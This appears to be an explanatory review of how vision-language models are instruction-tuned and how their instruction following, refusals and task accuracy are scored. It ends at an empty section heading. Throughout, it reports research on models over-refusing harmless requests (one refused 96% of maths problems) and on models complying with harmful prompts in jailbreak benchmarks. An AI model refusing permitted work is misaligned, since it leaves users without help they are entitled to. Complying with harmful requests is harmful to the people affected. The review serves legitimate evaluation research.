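# Instruction tuning in vision-language models: instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and task performance

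## How vision-language models are built and how their behaviour is scored

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph of a street and ask what the sign says, or leave out the image and use it like any other chatbot. Most such models start from an existing language model. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field into four overlapping families by training method. One family joins a language model, called the backbone, to an image encoder and learns a mapping between them, which often takes less computation than training both from scratch.

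The backbone may be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has also been trained to do what users ask and, in some cases, to refuse harmful requests. Developers then train either kind further on images. The finished model's behaviour can therefore come from the backbone or from the later training, which can also damage what the backbone had learned.

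### From next-token prediction to instruction tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens and weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

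A base model has had only this training, so it continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both are plausible continuations.

Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) explain in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* that the hope is for the model to follow instructions on tasks that were not in the training set. Meta described its method in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open models. Annotators first wrote prompts and the desired answers, and Meta stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a small set of carefully made examples worked better than millions of third-party ones. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but Meta set the loss to zero on the prompt, so the model learns only from the answer.

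Preference training comes next. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two responses and picks the better one. Meta collected over a million such choices and used them to train a reward model, a network that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In its basic form the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Meta then had the chat model generate several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained on it. In the last rounds it added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

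Safety fine-tuning runs alongside these steps. Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful content and paired them with safe answers. Meta also trained a separate reward model for safety, because a single reward model had to balance helpfulness against caution. In a third technique, context distillation, developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful prompt, record the safer answer, and train the model to give that answer without the sentence.

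Meta tested the effect of adding safety data by holding its helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raising the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and the mean helpfulness score stayed flat, but the model also refused more harmless requests. These refusals stayed very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, one of which asked for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

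Many instruction-tuned models have had far less safety training than others. One is Vicuna, the backbone in much of the early vision-language research. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced the first version, which the developers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. They warned that they had not optimised it enough to guarantee safety. Version 1.5 starts from Llama 2 and uses about 125,000 such conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* lists only supervised training, with no preference or safety stage. Vicuna probably learned some refusals from ChatGPT's replies. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) points out that many ShareGPT conversations contain an unsafe request followed by a guarded reply from ChatGPT. It is unclear how many of these reached Vicuna, because LMSYS filtered out some inappropriate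 samples from the first version's data.

In Meta's human evaluation of answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, Llama 2-Chat produced fewer violations than Vicuna. Meta chose the prompts and wrote the rating guidelines, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but its direction fits how the two models were trained. Mistral 7B Instruct, another instruction-tuned model, is even more permissive. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the test, and Mistral then added a note describing the model as intentionally unmoderated.

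A model labelled "instruction-tuned" tends to do what it is asked, but it may refuse often or rarely. If replacing Vicuna with a base model has little effect on refusals, the same may not be true of replacing Llama 2-Chat, because Vicuna is a chat model with weak safety training.

### Image encoder, projector, backbone

Most of the controlled studies are based on LLaVA, a design that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is old for this field, but the 2026 overview *From Pixels to Prompts* still presents it as a strong and simple open design. LLaVA's parts are easiest to follow in the notation of Karamcheti and colleagues.

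The image encoder $V_\omega$ first cuts an image $x_{\text{img}}$ into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what is there. An image of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The usual encoder is CLIP. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images to give each image a vector similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the same batch.

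A projector $F_\psi$ converts CLIP's patch vectors into the form that a language model expects. A language model represents each text token as an embedding, which is also a list of numbers, and the projector gives every patch vector the same length as an embedding. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results.

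The backbone $\text{LM}_\theta$ then receives the converted patches and the embedded text prompt as one sequence:

$$u_{\text{gen}}=\text{LM}_\theta\big([\,F_\psi(V_\omega(x_{\text{img}}))\,;\,\text{embed}(u_{\text{prompt}})\,]\big).$$

The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end, and $u_{\text{gen}}$ is the text that comes out. From the backbone's side an image is a few hundred extra tokens of an unfamiliar kind. Training lowers the loss

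$$\mathcal{L}(\omega,\psi,\theta)=-\log p(\hat{u}\mid x_{\text{img}},u_{\text{prompt}})=-\sum_i \log p(\hat{u}_i\mid x_{\text{img}},u_{\text{prompt}},\hat{u}_{<i}),$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the answer in the training set and $\hat{u}_{<i}$ is the part of it before token $i$. This is the pretraining loss with an image added to the context, and only the tokens of the answer count. No term in it rewards refusing a harmful request or keeping to a word limit. The model learns such things, or keeps them, only so far as the training examples happen to support them.

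### What each stage of training changes

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages.

| Stage | Training data in the first LLaVA | Image encoder | Projector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | about 595,000 images with captions | frozen | updated | frozen |
| Visual instruction tuning | about 158,000 instructions and answers about images | frozen | updated | updated |

The first stage leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so it behaves as before when given text alone. The second stage updates them. Liu and colleagues, who built LLaVA, list the language model's weights among the parameters trained in stage two. *From Pixels to Prompts* instead describes most of the language model as frozen throughout, with only a subset of its weights changing, but the builders' account should take precedence. If most of the weights were frozen, forgetting in the backbone would be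 a much smaller worry. The first stage is also optional. Karamcheti and colleagues dropped it without harming benchmark results, and without it the backbone starts to change from the first training step.

What a model learns in the second stage depends on the data. For the first LLaVA, GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers from captions and object coordinates supplied as text, without seeing any images. The LLaVA-1.5 mixture is larger, with about 665,000 examples. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) sorts the visual examples by answer format. About a quarter are open-ended conversations, and the rest ask for single words, short captions, option letters or box coordinates. The mixture also includes some 40,000 ShareGPT conversations without images, a practice called text-only co-training. Karamcheti and colleagues identify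 these conversations as the mixture's only source of safety data. A backbone trained on this mixture therefore gets many examples of brief answers and very few of refusals.

### Scoring instruction following

An instruction-following score measures whether a reply obeys the stated constraints, regardless of whether its content is correct. The standard test is IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses only instructions that a short program can check, because people could disagree about whether a reply obeyed an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as writing 450 to 500 words, replying entirely in JSON (a structured data format), or using no commas.

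IFEval yields four scores. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the reply obeys every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. A reply that meets two constraints out of three scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction, while the smaller PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 55.8%. Two papers that both report "IFEval accuracy" may therefore be using different measures.

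Each measure also has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type would make a plain text comparison fail. Loose scoring therefore tries every combination of removing such marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. It can also accept replies that break the instruction, because a reply that is too long may fit the limit once its first line is removed.

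Researchers still use this scheme, with changes. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, keeps all four numbers but gives zero to any reply that is incoherent or in the wrong language, whatever other constraints it meets. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on both IFEval and IFBench, a harder successor with 58 constraint types. For instructions that code cannot check, it uses FollowBench, in which a language model grades the replies.

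*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that instruction following needs its own score. It compares methods for picking a smaller, better set of training examples. The selected sets improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data still gave better results on IFEval. IFEval contains no images, but researchers can run it on a vision-language model with text prompts to measure directly how much of the backbone's instruction-following ability remains.

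### Scoring refusal

Refusal is scored with two rates. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a useless model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, and a model that answers every request has an over-refusal rate of zero.

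Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure how often models refuse safe requests, while checking whether they comply with unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another places violence in a video game, and another asks about historical events. A contrast set of 200 unsafe prompts makes small edits to the safe ones, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person. They labelled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which is a mix of the two. Any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, even if the answer is wrong.

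On XSTest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with its original system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Mistral's model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 0.8%, but it did poorly on the contrast set of unsafe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. XSTest is small and its unsafe prompts are only a control, so it cannot replace a full safety test.

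Röttger and colleagues read all the replies themselves because refusals vary so much in form. Most researchers have too many replies to do this, but they can use keyword matching instead. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as compliance if it does not open with a block or error message from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and has at least ten characters. This method is free and handled about 215,000 replies, but it makes predictable mistakes. It counts an unusually worded refusal as compliance. It can also count a reply as a refusal if the reply calls a request inappropriate and then fulfils it, a pattern Meta's testers found in early versions of Llama 2-Chat. The length rule is also a problem for vision-language models, because training on short answers makes them more likely to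 reply with only "Yes.", which has four characters and would count as a refusal.

The other option is a model judge, a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether it helps with the harmful request. The choice of judge can change how models rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look less safe than Sonnet.

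Scores from a model judge are hard to trust unless the judge has been checked against people. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared its judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, with two human raters. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and in all five errors it marked a reply as compliant when both raters considered it safe. The raters agreed with each other on 89% of replies, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. If a single unchecked judge finds a difference of a few points in harmful compliance between two models, that is weak evidence that the models differ. Comparisons are safest when the same judge scores both models and the gap is large.

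### Scoring answers to visual questions

Task accuracy is the share of questions about images that a model gets right. Karamcheti and colleagues assembled a typical set of twelve benchmarks. Four consist of open questions about everyday scenes or text in the picture, with short answers. Four require the model to locate an object by giving the coordinates of a box around it. The other four have closed answers, such as true or false, a count, or the right option in a question about a diagram. The researchers preferred these twelve benchmarks to tests in which a language model grades free text, because a fixed metric makes the effect of a design change easier to see.

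*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that model graders can also accept replies with no content as correct answers. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark up to 35% of the time, and some large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60 to 90% of cases.

Fixed metrics, however, can also make the score depend on the format of the reply. In an invented example, the image shows a red bus outside a station, the question is "What colour is the bus? Answer with one word", and the reference answer is "red". A model replies, "The bus outside the station is red." The colour is correct, but a scorer that compares the whole reply with the reference marks it wrong. A more lenient scorer that searches for the word "red" marks it right, but would also accept "The bus is not red". The reply "Blue" follows the one-word instruction but gets the colour wrong.

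The LLaVA-1.5 paper reports a real case of this kind. When asked the colour of a man's shirt, a partly trained model answered, "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." After Liu and colleagues added the line "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it answered "Yellow." Adding this line to the same question-answering data in training raised the score on MME, a test of yes/no questions, from 1197.0 to 1323.8. The score on GQA, which asks for short answers, changed little (from 47.0 to 46.8), and the score on MM-Vet, a test of free conversation, fell from 27.7 to 26.3. These changes came from telling the model what form its answer should take, with no new information about images. It is therefore hard to establish an alignment tax, a loss of task performance caused by instruction or safety training, on such benchmarks unless researchers have ruled out a change of format.

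### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Let $S_0$ be a score before visual training and $S_1$ the same score afterwards, with $I$ for an instruction-tuned backbone and $B$ for its base counterpart. The difference $S_1(I)-S_1(B)$ tests whether the choice of backbone matters to the finished model, and $S_1(I)-S_0(I)$ tests whether visual training undoes what the instruction-tuned backbone had learned.

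Suppose that an instruction-tuned backbone follows 80% of instructions and its base counterpart follows 20%, and that both follow 50% after the same visual training. The choice of backbone then makes no difference to the final score, even though visual training lowered the first model's score by 30 points and raised the second's by 30. If the base model had finished at 10% instead, the instruction-tuned model would have lost just as much, but the choice would matter a lot. Karamcheti and colleagues trained from both Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5 but tested only the finished models, which does not show how much either one lost during training. Studies that follow a single backbone leave open whether a base model would have reached the same score.

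The language backbone cannot take an image, so a fair before-and-after comparison gives it and the vision-language model the same text. If a model refuses a harmful request in text but complies when a picture comes with it, the refusal behaviour may still be in the weights, but the model fails to apply it to the new kind of input. A similar check is needed to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only the expected answer format. One tool for this is a verbalizer, which maps the words a model uses to the labels a test expects. In an example from Lou and colleagues, it maps "great" to "positive".

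## Base and instruction-tuned language models compared on text

A base model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not answer in the required format. Text-only comparisons suggest that instruction tuning quickly fixes the format problem. Its effect on refusals depends on the safety examples in the training data, and its effect on accuracy varies between models and tests.

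### Learning the format before the task

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied how much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from using the instructions. They used NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They trained T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on one set of tasks and tested it on 119 others. In the classification tasks, the reply must be one of a fixed set of labels.

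Before tuning, only 27% of T5's replies to the classification tasks were valid labels, and 12.78% were correct. Training on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a valid label at random gives a score of 42.6%, so the tuned model had learned what an answer looks like but was otherwise about as accurate as random guessing. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, so the model did learn something about the tasks themselves.

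Kung and Peng then removed most of the content from the instructions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of labels, and for tasks that require a written answer they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions. In another experiment, they trained models with worked examples that had the right format but wrong answers. This did almost no harm with 50 or fewer training examples per task, and only a little at 200.

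Tuned models can still use the content of a prompt. When the researchers put wrong worked examples into the prompt at test time, scores fell. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Deleting the task definition lowered Alpaca's score on written answers, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 44.4 to 34.8, so the model was using the definition. Its classification score fell much less, from 45.1% to 41.7%. The study covers no model above 7 billion parameters and no preference training, so the near-total reliance on format may be specific to small models with light tuning.

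A high score on a familiar task is therefore poor evidence that a model follows instructions, because the model may do the usual thing whatever the prompt asks. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this by asking for something unusual. They told instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to a maths problem. Their failure rate is

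$$P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}=y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}}=y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer under the unusual one. It counts only questions that the model got right when asked normally, so a model cannot appear obedient merely by being bad at the task.

The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, answered 70% of the questions in a reading-comprehension test correctly. When told to choose a wrong option on those questions, it still chose the correct one 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 95% correctly under the standard instruction and still chose the correct option in only 4% of cases when told to choose a wrong one. Results for sentiment classification were similar. On one of the three datasets, the smallest model failed to follow the changed instruction in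 96% of cases and the largest in 3%.

The maths results are less clear. The smallest model solved only 27% of one set of word problems, so it was hardly competent to begin with, and its failure rate was 61%. The 2-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of 24% on the same set. On another set, the largest model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter model (18% against 5%).

The test is also demanding. For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and read the answer from its first token, so the model had to work out the right answer and replace it without writing anything down. That restriction may have caused some of the failures. They tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much instruction tuning had helped. The results do show that a small model can be accurate after tuning but largely unresponsive to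 an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior.

### Base models that already refuse

Some base models often refuse harmful requests, even though they are trained only to continue text. On 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. The scoring used keyword matching, so it probably missed some of the base models' refusals.

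Base models may refuse harmful requests because ChatGPT's replies have spread across the web into pretraining data, where models learn that an assistant often answers such requests with an apology. This would explain Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which came out after ChatGPT and often refuse in similar language. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, even though its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it did not understand or could not help. People often write such sentences, so LLaMA 1 could have learned to refuse from ordinary web text.

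Developers' choices about pretraining data offer another explanation. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. The Qwen team mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and used Qwen models to write some of the text. A "base" model pretrained on instruction data has already had some instruction tuning. This makes recent comparisons of base and tuned models harder to interpret than those from 2023, because the models being compared are more alike.

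Adding an activation pattern associated with refusal to the base models' internal states made them refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. For Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, patterns from both the base and chat versions worked, which suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism already formed during pretraining. The link between the two versions was weaker for LLaMA 1. With only three models, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT text, model size or something else explains the difference.

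### Adding safety examples

Instruction tuning without safety data does not reliably strengthen these early refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and then gave it malicious ones. They judged 44 of the first 50 replies unsafe. The LLaMA 1 base model had refused about half of the JailbreakBench requests, so tuning on helpful answers may have made the model more compliant. But the prompts and scoring differed, and Bianchi and colleagues did not test the untuned model. Some safety-trained models have also refused less often after further training on harmless text.

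Adding a small number of safety examples to the training data made the models less harmful. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, used GPT-3.5 to turn them into instructions, and had it write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general training examples. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and the models were substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2 to 5% of the training set. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, a model from a different developer, behaved similarly.

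The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, the set of harmless requests with alarming wording. Fifty prompts are too few to locate the point where over-refusal begins, and a developer using different safety examples might reach it with fewer or more of them. Still, the useful range was narrow in this experiment, since over-refusal became severe at only two to four times the amount of data that had made the model much safer.

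The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. Similarly, the model without safety training would reject a hateful claim when asked for its opinion but write an argument for it when told to. In both cases, refusal of one form of request did not fully carry over to the same harm in another form. Bianchi and colleagues used only direct requests, so their results provide little evidence about users who actively try to get around a refusal.

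### Refusal triggers

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the harmless parts of the harmful training examples. A training prompt might read, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" The deception is harmful, but the prompt also contains a polite request for help and the ordinary activity of making a video. Because training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, the model may learn to associate all of these features with refusing. Xue and colleagues call the harmless features refusal triggers.

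To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt so that the harm disappeared and everything else stayed. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. They then made three further versions that moved progressively further from the original wording and content. Safety training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

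$$\alpha\sum_i \ell(x_h^i,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j,y_a^j).$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful prompt and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless prompt and $y_a$ its helpful answer, and $\ell$ is the loss on each pair. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on refusing.

The starting model was a variant of Llama 3 that refused only 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before safety training. With $\alpha=1$, when it was trained only on refusals, it refused all of them. With $\alpha=0.2$, it refused 71% of the closest rewrites and 45% of the most distant ones. This decline suggests that similarity to the harmful training examples caused many of the refusals. Measurements of the internal states of a Llama 2 model agreed with this, as harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to the triggers than those it answered.

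If the explanation is right, training a model to answer the triggers themselves should help more than training it on unrelated harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. After safety training with the Alpaca examples, the Llama 3 variant refused 57% of ordinary requests in a dialogue test and 96% of grade-school maths problems. With the trigger-based examples, it refused 21% and 1%. On one safety test, it complied with 8% of harmful requests after training with the trigger-based examples and 1.4% after training with the Alpaca examples, down from 86% before safety training.

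Even with the matched examples, the model still refused 56% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 10% before safety training. Refusal triggers seem to explain a large part of over-refusal, and some of it comes from a broader tendency to refuse anything near a sensitive subject. The study's rates are approximate because it detected refusals by keyword matching.

### Refusing more is not the same as being safer

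Even recent instruction-tuned models behave very differently from one another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 tuned models with publicly available weights. They collected over 7 million replies to four sets of prompts and had a larger language model label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Their harmful compliance rate counts only unsafe answers to harmful prompts, so harmless advice given in response to a harmful prompt is not counted.

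The figures below are for OR-Bench, a test made up mostly of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, plus some harmful requests.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

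The two rates were almost uncorrelated across all the models, with a correlation of −0.032. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5 7B did well on both.

The near-zero correlation in Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison is compatible with the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, in which more safety data reduced harm and increased over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues changed the amount of safety data in one training recipe, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared models whose developers used many different recipes. Adding refusals to a given recipe can involve a trade-off, even though a better recipe can still improve both rates. Developers therefore cannot conclude from the correlation that they can add refusal examples without increasing over-refusal.

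Of the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table, DeepSeek's, which was built on Qwen2.5 32B, gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of the harmful prompts, while Alibaba's own tuned version gave none. Both rarely refused harmless requests. Post-training can evidently produce very different safety behaviour from closely related starting weights, which fits the earlier contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat.

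Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal behaviour stays stable within a model family, but their evidence for this is weaker. On ToxiGen, a test built around hateful statements about social groups, the small Qwen models from three generations had over-refusal rates between 2.7% and 3.3%. The Llama rates varied more, at 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1. With so few generations in each family, the statistical tests did not reach significance.

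Over-refusal rates from a second judge model correlated almost perfectly with those from the first (0.990), but harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second. One of the researchers read 50 replies on which the judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with the first judge in 47 cases and with the second in 41. The two counts cannot both be right if the judges labelled each reply differently, so this check does little to show which judge to trust.

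### Task accuracy and the alignment tax

OpenAI gave an early account of the alignment tax in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human-written answers and human preferences. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, but reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

OpenAI's remedy was to keep some ordinary pretraining going during reinforcement learning. In simplified notation, the training maximised

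$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\!\left[\log\pi(z)\right].$$

The first term rewards a response $y$ that the reward model $r$ scores highly, and subtracts a penalty when the model $\pi$ moves too far from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the version trained only on human-written answers. The second term rewards the model for continuing to predict text $z$ from the pretraining data. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty and the pretraining term, respectively.

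Adding the pretraining term recovered much of the lost performance without making people like the responses less. It also worked better than raising $\beta$, though some losses remained, for example in translation. These results suggest that an alignment tax can come from forgetting, and that continuing to train on earlier data can reduce it. Text-only co-training in vision-language models relies on a similar idea.

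Safety data by itself need not lower benchmark accuracy. Bianchi and colleagues measured 77.16% accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000 of them. Results on two tests of everyday physical reasoning and elementary science were just as stable. These benchmarks usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to a few fixed answers, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation can still get full marks. They could therefore miss a loss as large as that of the Llama 3 variant that refused 96% of maths problems. However, Bianchi and colleagues also found that the quality of free-form answers to general instructions stayed stable, so their models had no comparable collapse.

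In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, a more recent study, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the statistics of the US population, such as how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. They compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks. They could not include Phi-4 because Microsoft had withheld the base version over safety concerns. A score of 0 means no better than a simple guess, and 100 means that the model's probabilities match the survey data as closely as sampling error allows.

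Tuning made no substantial difference overall, with some tuned models scoring worse than their base versions and others scoring better. This is expected if the knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and later training shifts it a little in either direction. However, the result is weak evidence about the alignment tax in general because every model did poorly. The best tuned models averaged only 17 or 33 on these tasks, depending on how the researchers asked the question, so there was little knowledge for tuning to destroy. A test of mathematics or coding could give a different result.

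### How the prompt can decide the comparison

Because a base model only continues text, researchers often use few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples before the new question. The base model can then continue the pattern by answering in the same form. A tuned model can usually answer without examples, so a test that provides none favours the tuned model. Part of its lead may disappear when both models are tested with the same examples.

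Chat templates, the fixed arrangements of markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply, can have a similar effect. A template appears throughout a tuned model's training but may be absent from a base model's. Given Gemma 2's chat template, the 9-billion-parameter base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, and it needed a slightly different template to give usable replies. The Qwen 1.5 base model worked well with Qwen's template. Comparing the two base models using their official templates would therefore make Qwen's seem far more capable, when much of the difference came from familiarity with the markers.

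Refusal rates are just as sensitive to the prompt. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also included Vicuna's opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, the same model refused 100%, though many of those replies were claims that it could not do the task.

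Tuned models are also sensitive to how an instruction is worded. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each unusual instruction in three ways. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings. It must have followed the instruction almost always under some phrasings and almost never under others, so a study that used only one could have reported a very low or very high failure rate.

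The method of obtaining answers from models can even reverse their ranking. Kung and Peng compared their tuned T5 with T0, another instruction-tuned model. T0 scored 34% on the classification tasks, below both the T5 model's 44% and random guessing, and only 65% of its replies were valid labels. Restricting both models to valid labels raised T0 to 51% and the T5 model to 47%, which shows that T0 had scored lower because of its answer format rather than weaker ability at the tasks.

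Plečko and colleagues avoided the format problem by looking only at the probabilities of the answer letters. In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.01 to the letter for "yes" and 0.03 to the letter for "no". They divide each by the total, which gives

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.03}=25\%.$$

This model would produce one of the two letters only 4% of the time if left to write freely, yet it receives a valid score. The method is fair to base models when the aim is to measure knowledge, but it hides a benefit of tuning, which is that users normally get an answer they can use. This may be one reason Plečko and colleagues found so little difference between base and tuned models.

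Training both models on the same data before testing removes much of the problem, because both learn the format. Kung and Peng did this with LLaMA 7B and its tuned version, Alpaca. Each prompt contained a task definition and one worked example.

| Model and training | Classification: correct answers | Written answers: overlap score |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA, no further training | 4.40% | 14.31 |
| Alpaca, no further training | 45.08% | 44.40 |
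| LLaMA, then trained on NatInst-V2 | 59.19% | 48.80 |
| Alpaca, then trained on NatInst-V2 | 59.33% | 48.69 |

Alpaca's earlier instruction tuning gave it an initial lead of about 40 points over LLaMA in classification. LLaMA scored so far below random guessing that it must often have failed to give a valid label, even with an example in the prompt. After the same further training, the two models were practically equal on both measures. Visual instruction tuning also trains a backbone on thousands of prompts and answers in a fixed format, so it could similarly remove a tuned backbone's advantage on text. The LLaMA and Alpaca results cover only task scores, and refusals might change differently because NatInst-V2 was not designed to teach them.

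## Training the same vision-language model from a base and an instruction-tuned backbone

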